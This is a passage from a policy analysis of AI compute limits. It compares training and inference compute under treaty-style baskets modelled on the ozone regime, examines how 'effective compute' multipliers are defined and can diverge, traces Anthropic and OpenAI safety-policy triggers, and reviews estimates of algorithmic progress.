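Early results made this look difficult. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) found that the scores of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used on each task, so each equal gain in score multiplied the compute needed. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the released o1 scored between 25 and 32%, and o3 scored between 76 and 88%. But the high setting of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute per puzzle as the low setting of o1, and it cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this test, and the published chart had no results for the two models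 at equal compute. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the chart how much of the gain came from training and how much from the extra running time.

Those figures are almost two years old, and newer models behave differently. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) separates models by whether they keep improving when they spend more compute on a task than they ever did in training. He argues that if one of the earliest reasoning models had used at most 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per task in training, it would have done no better with a million tokens than with 100,000. Some newer models keep improving well past their training maximum, though he thinks developers began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

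Tillman proposes two numbers to describe this. The ceiling is the most compute a model can use before it stops improving, as a multiple of the training maximum. The slope is how fast the model improves beyond the training maximum, compared with the trend up to that point. Both probably vary by subject. Tillman expects high ceilings in mathematics and hacking, where partial progress is easier to recognise, and lower ones where it is hard to recognise. His essay offers a framework and doesn't measure either number for particular models. Outsiders would struggle to do so because they don't know how much compute a developer spent per task in training.

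The number of answers also matters, because a developer trains a model once but uses extra compute for longer reasoning on every answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could reach the same ability either by adding 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training or by raising the compute for each answer from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP. Longer reasoning uses less compute in total up to about nine billion answers, so it could be the worse choice for a popular chatbot. For a state that wants a million answers to difficult questions about weapons or hacking, longer reasoning takes about 9,000 times less compute than the extra training would.

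### One limit and three outcomes

Suppose a state has agreed to a basket limit of 100 units of compute a year, covering training and use together. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The state has been putting 80 units into training and 20 into use. It then moves 40 units from training to use, leaving 40 for training and 60 for use. The number of questions stays the same, so each answer gets three times as much compute, but the state still reports a total of 100 units.

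Whether its AI gets better depends on how much extra running compute it takes to make up for halving the training.

| Kind of work | Running compute needed to make up for half the training | Training budget that would give the same ability at the old running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with answers that are easy to check | 2 times as much | 120 |
| Planning, where progress is hard to judge | 10 times as much | 56 |
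| Any task on which the model has reached its ceiling | No amount is enough | 40 |

The starting point was 80. In mathematics, the state now performs as if it had increased its training budget by half, even though it has cut that budget by half. In planning, it is 30% worse off. A regulator who gave use a higher weight to prevent the gain in mathematics would also penalize the state for moves that make its AI weaker.

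Timing is another problem. The ozone treaty limits new production, and EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995) confirms that companies could keep using gas they had made before the phase-out. Unlike a stock of halon, a trained model doesn't run out, so the next year the state could stop training and use all 100 units to run the model it already has.

### Limiting a share of the computing

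Dean and Larsen's November 2026 plan for logging and publishing how chip time is used avoids most of these exchange rates. Each company would record who ran each job and what data it used, sort the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it helps at all to make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer.

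Their example shows how a company might divide its computing before and after a limit:

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including training | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

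The first two rows form the controlled basket, which shrinks from 66% to 20%. An hour of compute in the basket counts the same whether it is used for pretraining, reinforcement learning or experiments. Most of the compute moved out of the basket goes to customers, so the company can still earn money from its chips.

The plan still needs one set of weights, for the chips. Dean and Larsen suggest converting them to "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* gives a simple version of the calculation, which divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. This weight resembles an ODP because it is a property of the chip and comes from published specifications.

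However, peak speed leaves out a good deal. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 300,000 of the most advanced chips, tightly connected in data centres built for huge training runs. The other has perhaps 50,000 of the most advanced chips and makes up the rest with large numbers of weaker ones. The first country is much better placed to train a frontier model.

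Limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to a use such as research avoids some of this trouble. If the company owns only one type of chip, the chip's weight cancels out. If it uses 50,000 new chips for research and 50,000 old ones to serve customers, the weight matters. Research takes 67% of the total if a new chip counts as two old ones, and 75% if it counts as three. That is a sizeable error, but far smaller than the range of 1 to 50 in Ho and colleagues' estimate of yearly algorithmic progress.

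A percentage limit doesn't cap the total amount of compute used for capabilities research. A company that doubles its stock of chips can double its capabilities research without breaking a 20% limit, and 20% of the largest developer's compute may exceed everything a small rival has. Better algorithms also make each permitted hour of compute more productive. Going from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3, which is less than Ho and colleagues' central estimate of one year's efficiency gain. Progress should slow, since experiments also need compute, but it would continue. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, by one year. They think that is probably too little and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

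Another option is to restrict which models a company can use for research. Under a six-month lag, for example, its researchers could only use AI that was at least six months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a compute cap slows AI R&D immediately and a lag helps more in the long term, so the best policy would combine them.

### One basket or several

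One large basket avoids disputes over where to draw lines between uses of compute. Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what AI can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

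Separate limits on training and use don't require a conversion rate between the two, but they do require a rule for telling them apart, and a company would have an incentive to classify its jobs under the looser limit. Halons and CFCs are chemically different, so a company couldn't move a substance from one group to the other by relabelling it.

The ozone groups suggest putting uses of compute under one limit when the exchange rate between them is roughly known or when they are too entangled to separate. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and the internal use of models for research are too entangled to separate, and Lifland's overhang is a further reason to limit them together. Serving customers belongs outside that limit, because a cap on its total compute would mostly restrict ordinary use, while the danger comes from a small number of answers that each take an enormous amount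 of compute. A limit on the compute for any single task, perhaps with permits that depend on the hazard, would address that danger more directly.

Governments could still allow some exchange between the groups if each trade reduced the amount exchanged by enough. For companies that destroyed old gas in return for the right to make new gas, EPA set the reduction at 15% in 1995, and three commenters wanted 50%. In the invented example, a 50% reduction would have turned the 40 units of training into 20 units of use, leaving the state at 80 in mathematics, where it started. If longer reasoning replaced training more easily than that, even a 50% reduction would be too small.

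## How effective compute is defined, and why one training run can have two values

A limit that adjusts for better algorithms requires a measure of how much better they are. Effective compute is the usual candidate. Its definition is short, but two engineers can correctly calculate values for the same training run that differ by a third.

### Reading a multiplier off a curve

The formula is:

E = A × C

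Effective compute (E) is the raw training compute in FLOP (C) multiplied by an efficiency multiplier (A). To find A, an engineer works out how much compute the reference recipe (a fixed set of algorithms and data) would need to perform as well as the new model, and divides that by C.

The engineer gets this figure from a scaling curve. When a developer trains larger and larger models with one recipe, the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, tends to fall smoothly:

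L = L₀ + aC^(−α)

L₀ is the loss that the recipe would never get below, however much compute it used. The other two constants describe the loss above that floor: a is its size at one unit of compute, and α is how quickly it shrinks. The developer fits all three to a series of smaller runs. Solving for C turns a loss back into an amount of compute:

C = (a ÷ (L − L₀))^(1/α)

In an invented example, the reference recipe has L₀ = 1.5, a = 0.5 and α = 0.1, with compute measured in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of one unit gives a loss of 2.0. A newer recipe reaches a loss of 1.897 with three units. The reference recipe would need (0.5 ÷ 0.397)¹⁰, or about 10 units, to reach that loss, so the new run has an effective compute of about 10²⁶ FLOP and a multiplier of about 3.3.

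Raising a number to the tenth power magnifies small errors. If the new model's loss were 1.887, only 0.01 lower, the answer would be 13 units. The reference curve is also uncertain, because the engineer has to extend it to ten times the size of the largest run. A curve with L₀ = 1.6, a = 0.4 and α = 0.119 stays within 0.004 of the one above from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could hardly tell them apart, but it gives an answer of about 12 units. If a new recipe reached a loss below the reference recipe's floor, no amount of compute would let the reference recipe match it, and the multiplier would have no finite value.

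The developer's actual compute, C, cancels out of the formula, because finding A means dividing by C and finding E means multiplying by C again. E is the amount of compute that the reference recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. Once a model exists, a regulator could therefore calculate its effective compute from its loss alone. But a limit on training has to work before the run is finished, when there is no final loss to measure, so someone has to forecast A and multiply it by the planned C. Ozone officials don't have this problem, because the ODP of a gas is listed in the annex before a factory makes any.

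### Davidson's two answers

Davidson's invented company shows how the forecast can go wrong. Its 2026 model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would have taken 10²⁶ with the 2025 recipe:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) = 3.3

Davidson then has the company run the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of its 2025 run. The smaller model does as well as the 2025 recipe would with 2.5 × 10²⁵:

(2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²⁵ = 2.5

Both answers are valid. They differ because the new recipe contains a scale-dependent improvement, which saves a larger share of the compute in a larger run. Davidson's example is "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text.

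The right figure depends on the question. Davidson wants to know whether an intelligence explosion could happen while the supply of chips barely grows. Nobody could then move up to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 2.5 applies. A regulator who wants to know how capable the 2026 model is should use 3.3, because the company did train at the larger scale.

Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the kind of calculation that gives 3.3. He doesn't think this inflates the figures much, since companies probably compare their recipes every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question. The inflation could be larger under a treaty, which would keep one reference for years while training runs grew.

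The gap could determine whether a company broke the law. Suppose the limit is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute and an annex gives the 2026 training recipe a multiplier of 2.5. A run that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 7.5 × 10²⁵ and be legal. With the multiplier for the run's actual size, it would count as 10²⁶ and exceed the limit.

### When one multiplier would be enough

A single number would work for every run if the new recipe needed the same fraction of the old recipe's compute at every level of performance. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic scale, the two recipes' curves would then be parallel, with a horizontal gap of log A everywhere. In the formula, this requires both recipes to have the same L₀ and α, so only a can differ.

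If α differs, the gap changes with scale. With the invented reference recipe above, Davidson's two answers imply that α rises from 0.1 to about 0.126, so the multiplier grows as C^0.26. Only the table's rows for 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP are Davidson's, and the others extend his example by assuming that both curves keep their shape.

| Raw compute (FLOP) | Multiplier | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
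| 10²³ | 0.75 | 7.5 × 10²² |
| 10²⁴ | 1.4 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 | 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁶ | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

At 10²³ FLOP the new recipe is worse than the old one, which Davidson says can happen with real innovations. A university laboratory that could afford only runs of that size would conclude that the new recipe was useless.

Total effective compute also depends on how the raw compute is divided among runs. One run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 4.6 × 10²⁶, but ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, which use the same raw compute, together count as only 2.5 × 10²⁶. Under ozone-depletion potentials, ten factories that each make a tonne of CFC-12 count the same as one factory that makes ten tonnes.

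### What a treaty would have to define

Negotiators would first need to write down the full reference recipe, including the model design, the training text and the easily overlooked ratio of text to parameters. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If this takes three times the compute to reach the same loss, the effective compute is unchanged but the multiplier drops to a third, even though the algorithms are the same. Two laboratories that chose different ratios would also produce different reference curves from the same algorithms.

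A measure of effective compute based on loss leaves out gains in how efficiently a model runs. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers a speculative guess at how a developer might use a tenfold gain from better software. The developer could run three times as many copies of a model, each 1.25 times as fast. The model's skill could also rise from that of, say, the 1,000th-best person in a profession to that of the 50th-best. If the developer instead used the whole gain to run more copies of a model no better than the last one, effective compute measured this way would not increase.

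The treaty would also have to choose a scale for the measurement. A fixed scale allows one published number per recipe, but with errors like the one in Davidson's example. Measuring at the size of each run is more accurate but requires a new calculation every time. A possible compromise is to publish a curve of multipliers by run size, if developers agree to reveal how their recipes scale.

Effective compute also depends on how performance is measured. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, Anthropic (2023) gave loss on a test set as an example. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, related to the dangers it was watching for. The result then depends on the weights and the type of average. If a company adds more code to its training text, the multiplier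 might be 6 on coding and 2 on science (invented figures). Equal weights give 4 with an ordinary average and 3.5 with a geometric one, while a regulator worried about hacking would want to use the 6. Benchmark scores are another option, but they have problems too.

People would probably disagree most about which improvements to count. Patel and Han found that better data had improved efficiency more than better model designs had, so leaving data out would remove most of the gain they measured. Post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning and the tools it works with) matters about as much. In a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for more raw compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal guess of 3 for post-training. The yearly efficiency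 multiplier is therefore 8.4 with post-training and 2.8 without it.

Anthropic used the figure of 35-fold yearly growth to define a danger level at which AI would be dramatically speeding up AI research. A model would reach that level by causing two years' growth in one year, a factor of 35 × 35, which the company rounded to 1,000. Without post-training, the same rule would give a factor of about 140. Elsewhere in the same policy, the company had no metric for post-training, so it left post-training out of effective compute and counted it in months.

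With distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the multiplier depends on whether the regulator counts the larger model's compute. Suppose the small model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and performs as well as the reference recipe would with 10²⁶. Its multiplier is 100, or about 1 if the regulator includes the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the larger model. The effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP either way, because it depends only on performance. But a regulator who had approved the run in advance, using an ordinary multiplier of 3, would have expected 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of more than 30.

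### How Anthropic and OpenAI used the unit

Both companies once wrote effective compute into their safety policies, mainly to decide when to test a model. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute that would have been needed to train a model without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques.

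The company aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so its tests would raise the alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. A model just below the alarm level at one test would then be at most at two-thirds of the danger level by the next. Even if the company had underestimated the growth between tests by a quarter, the model would have been at only 89% of the danger level.

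OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a tighter threshold, calling for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". It didn't define effective compute. Listing breakthroughs separately is odd, since effective compute ought to include them already. Perhaps OpenAI doubted that the measure would reflect them in time.

Anthropic loosened its rule in October 2024. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying that quarterly testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the new schedule weaker, partly because the company now promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

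By March 2025 Anthropic was calling the measurement of effective compute "an open research question" and warning that it might switch to another metric. Even so, if a model in training reached the effective compute of one that needed stronger security, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

Neither trigger is still in use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the doubling rule with a list of what the company must test, including every frontier model it plans to release to the public and any distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A company that tests every major release has little need for effective compute as a way to decide when to test. The framework's twelve-item change log doesn't mention the old rule, but its introduction says that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities "without as much training", so OpenAI releases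 better models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reports on risk every three to six months and publishes a separate analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model. Effective compute now appears only in a footnote, as an example of what doubling the rate of progress would mean. The change log gives no specific reason for dropping the fourfold trigger. The company's main argument for the rewrite was that a developer who paused alone could let less careful rivals take the lead, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the new version, describes a move away from "hard commitments". Anthropic may therefore have dropped the trigger because it wanted fewer binding rules. Difficulty with measurement probably contributed, since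 the company was already measuring post-training in months.

OpenAI now uses raw compute where the law requires it and tests everywhere else. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it relies on legal compute thresholds. In August the company announced, based on internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

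The unit had to meet much lower standards for these triggers than it would for a treaty. Each company compared its new models with its own earlier ones, so it never had to agree on a reference with a competitor. If it got a multiplier wrong, it usually just ran a test somewhat too early or too late.

### A recipe in the place of CFC-11

The reference recipe has a multiplier of 1 by definition, just as CFC-11 has an ODP of 1, and the choice of reference is partly arbitrary in both systems. But errors in an atmospheric model mostly cancel out of an ODP, whereas an error in extending the reference curve affects only the reference recipe, so all of it ends up in the multiplier. This is why two reference curves that were almost identical up to 10²⁵ FLOP gave values of 10 and 12 units for the same training run.

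Scientists can also easily rerun their model for CFC-11. Checking a reference recipe at 10²⁶ FLOP would mean training a model with outdated methods, which would take about ten thousand A100 chips a full year at their top rated speed. In practice it would take two or three times as many chips, because real training runs fall well short of that speed. The check would also defeat the purpose of the limit, because it would create a second model of the kind the treaty restricts. By definition, this reference model would be as capable as the new model whose effective compute the regulator wanted to check.

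Effective compute would also soon exceed the largest scale at which anyone had trained the reference recipe. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years after the reference date would have an effective compute of about 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If nobody had trained the reference recipe beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator would be extrapolating the recipe's curve to about 650 times that compute.

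A treaty could adopt a newer reference every few years, as statisticians do with price indices, but the parties would have to convert the old limit into the new unit. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP of 2025-level effective compute and the parties switch to Davidson's 2026 recipe. With the multiplier of 2.5, the new limit would be 4 × 10²⁵. But the 2026 recipe needs only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the old limit. If the curves keep their shape, 4 × 10²⁵ would equal about 1.4 × 10²⁶ in the old unit, so changing the unit would raise the limit by more than 40%. The parties could avoid this by using the multiplier that applies at the limit, but a treaty with different limits for models of different sizes would need a separate conversion for each.

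## What measurements of algorithmic progress show

A limit on effective compute requires an estimate of how fast training methods improve. Some researchers compare existing models and calculate how much less compute the later ones needed. Others retrain small models with old and new methods. Estimates of the gain in a single year range from none to fiftyfold, and much of the disagreement comes from the size of the models involved.

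### Early estimates from past models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. That is a factor of 1.7 a year. The figure is a ratio between two networks, so it has no statistical interval. AlexNet's accuracy was also a very modest target by 2019, so the result is a poor guide to gains at the frontier.

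Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), fitted a statistical model to published results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to separate the improvements due to more compute, more data and better algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given performance every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to a 2.5-fold reduction per year, with a range of 1.4 to 8.

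A team led by Anson Ho made a similar measurement for text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 test results from models of 2012 to 2023. The team found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months (5 to 14), or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). Over the whole period, it fell by a factor of about 22,000.

Studies like these have trouble separating causes, because developers adopted better methods and bought more chips at the same time.

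### Three Llama families, three answers

The estimate of 6 from Ho and colleagues comes from a later project, also led by Anson Ho, that tried to get round this problem. They started with groups of models that differ only in size. Meta released its Llama models in several sizes per generation, and trained each generation with one recipe. Within a generation, any difference in ability should therefore come from compute:

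score = k × ln(F) + b

The score is their combined benchmark result, F is the training compute, and b stands for the quality of the recipe. The slope, k, is how much the score rises as compute grows. It averaged 0.168 across three generations. With k fixed, they could work out b for other models and see how fast it rose among the best ones, which was 0.297 points a year. Converting the points back into compute gives the estimate:

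e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on k, as a rougher calculation shows. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 points a year. If k is 0.168, a developer who kept the same training recipe would have needed e^(0.55 ÷ 0.168), or about 26 times as much compute each year to keep up. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimate that training compute actually grew about 4.1-fold a year. Better algorithms must have supplied the rest, a factor of a little over 6 a year (26 ÷ 4.1). If k is 0.12, the compute needed grows 98-fold a year, and the factor from better algorithms rises to 24.

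The three generations gave quite different slopes:

| Family | k | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) | Same, following the most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2–10) | 8 times (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1–10) | 4 times (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7–50) | 30 times (20–40) |

The stated range of 1 to 50 runs from the bottom of the LLaMA 2 interval to the top of the LLaMA 3.1 interval. The last column tracks the models with the best recipe at each date rather than those with the highest score. Its central estimate is 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

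Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result. One possible explanation is that Meta distilled the smaller models from the largest one, which would make them better than expected from their own training compute and flatten the slope. As far as the researchers know, Meta didn't do this, so they had no strong reason to exclude the family. Without the LLaMA 3.1 models, the rough calculation above gives between 4 and 5.

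This relies heavily on only twelve models, four per generation, all from one company. The method also assumes that k is constant, so a better recipe saves the same share of compute in a run of 10²¹ FLOP as in one of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this.

The 6 is consistent with the earlier 2.8. The 2.8 comes from the 2024 study, which measured how well models predict text. The 6 is based on the benchmark scores of finished models, so it includes the benefits of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

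### Putting the old parts back

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) works backward from a modern model. If language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, replacing the modern model's parts with the old ones should remove most of that gain.

They began with a very small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, invented in 2017, is the design behind almost every large language model since. They changed one part at a time, retrained the model and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A run like this takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, or three seconds on an A100 at its rated speed.

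| Change | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|
| Newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding word order (rotary for sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer method of adjusting parameters (AdamW for SGD) | 1.67 |
| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

The multipliers also didn't combine as expected. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four old parts. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They guess that a single old part does more damage when the other parts are new than when they are old. If a treaty annex listed a multiplier for each technique, a regulator who multiplied these values would have overstated the combined gain by a factor of 2.7.

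They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that led the field before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Some improvements were hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other papers: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, about 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to 76, about 1/290 of 22,000.

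### Where the missing factor went

Gundlach and colleagues next looked for the missing gains in larger models. They trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. These models are still tiny, and the final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia chips.

The modern Transformer improved faster with scale than the LSTM, with a scaling exponent α of 0.093 against 0.067. The efficiency gap between them was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, and the fitted curves imply a gap of about 77-fold at the compute developers typically used in 2017. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. The small improvements since 2017 therefore seem to give much the same gain at any size, while the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grows with scale.

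A second scale-dependent improvement is a better division of compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others advised putting most of any increase in compute into a bigger model. In 2022 a DeepMind team, with a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 advice wastes little compute in small runs but much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas without testing it, and they acknowledge that many developers may never have followed the 2020 advice closely.

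Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives:

- 352 for the move from LSTMs to early Transformers;
- 3.7 for the better division of compute;
- 2.6 for everything else, including mixture of experts.

The product is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the product, which is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

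However, the largest runs used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation assumes that the curves hold over a further factor of about 100,000 in compute. If the true difference between the two exponents is up to 25% larger or smaller than measured, the 3,360 could be anything from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still agree with the experiment at 10¹⁶ FLOP. With a looser way of varying the fit, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap.

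The finding that gains depend on scale looks much better supported than the 3,360 figure, because the gap widened within the range the team tested and the fits there are close.

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Historical studies of algorithmic progress follow models that grew larger every year. If nobody had invented anything after 2017, developers would still have trained larger Transformers, and each would have saved more compute relative to an LSTM of equal performance. A statistician comparing them with the models of 2012 would have recorded steady algorithmic progress.

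Gundlach and colleagues worked through such a case, using a series of Transformers whose recipe, including mixture of experts, stays the same while compute grows as it has in practice. The series' efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. (They took the factor of 2 from other researchers' tests and assumed it was the same at every size, though they accept that newer versions may save more in larger runs, as in Davidson's example.) A treaty with the wrong reference recipe would therefore tighten its limit every year even if nobody had discovered a better algorithm.

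Better training data probably explains part of the remaining gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training text and did not include its effect in the 3,360. Patel and Han found that better data made small runs 12 times as efficient, which would more than account for a gap of 6.5, although their period was 2019 to 2025. The 2024 study's estimate may also be too high. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that larger runs tend to look more efficient in this kind of data, and that correcting for the bias might cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

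The annual rates are also closer than they look. Gundlach and colleagues compare their own factor of 2.1 a year with the earlier 2.83. But 2.83 a year compounded over eleven years would give a factor of more than 90,000, and a total of 22,000 over that period is only 2.5 a year.

The historical figures are the better starting point for a limit on frontier models, because the small experiments used runs a billion times smaller than those a treaty would cover. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the entire gain since 2012 is perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware in ten years. A regulator who relied on that estimate would set the weight far too low.

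The historical rate may be too high as a forecast, though, because it comes from a period when training compute grew about fourfold a year. A treaty would stop that growth. Existing methods would then yield no further gains from scale, and researchers would find it harder to notice new methods that only help in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress for these reasons. A treaty that used the old rate might therefore tighten faster than it needed to.

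### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure is the best recent evidence from inside a leading company. McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that algorithms have improved so fast that they account for most of the growth in capability, and that a training run's total compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no restriction on its research.

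He still thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. This favours limiting a company's whole budget for improving AI rather than single training runs, and Westover and Sheffield want to define limits of this kind. A company that never trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP could still use many times that much compute on research into better models.

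According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. This would counteract the slowdown that Gundlach and colleagues expect under a cap. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which the company has backed since June, would affect it more than most.

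There is little reason to doubt the figure. Companies have an interest in sounding efficient, but publishing it also gives competitors information and strengthens the case for rules that would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

It doesn't provide a multiplier, however, because Anthropic gave only a ceiling for "most" of its models, without a figure for each one or an estimate of what an older recipe would have needed. An outsider can conclude that the multiplier is large but can't tell whether it is 3 or 20 a year.

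The disclosure does suggest that outside estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses on the forum LessWrong about training runs, had put the models he calls Opus 4.x at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the announcement, he began to consider a quarter of that figure. If Ho and colleagues' data overstated the compute of recent models by a factor of 4 but were right about older ones, their method would have understated the quality of the recent recipes by 0.23 points, which is more than nine months of algorithmic progress at their central rate.

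The pace may also have changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More compute could explain some of this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a researcher at METR, which published the analysis, thinks efficiency is a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research. A weight that negotiators had set using data from 2022 to 2025 could already be badly out of date.

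### Agreements that watch only large clusters

Many proposals for international limits on AI rely on inspectors who monitor large clusters of chips and ignore small ones. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for most of these proposals. The post's example is Plan A, which would make new training methods public. Plan A's designers considered this safe because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use those methods. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already.

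Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew the milder conclusion that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. In the commenter's view, frontier training needs less compute than people thought. Better methods also seem easier to find, and that ease matters more under a plan that shares the methods with everyone.

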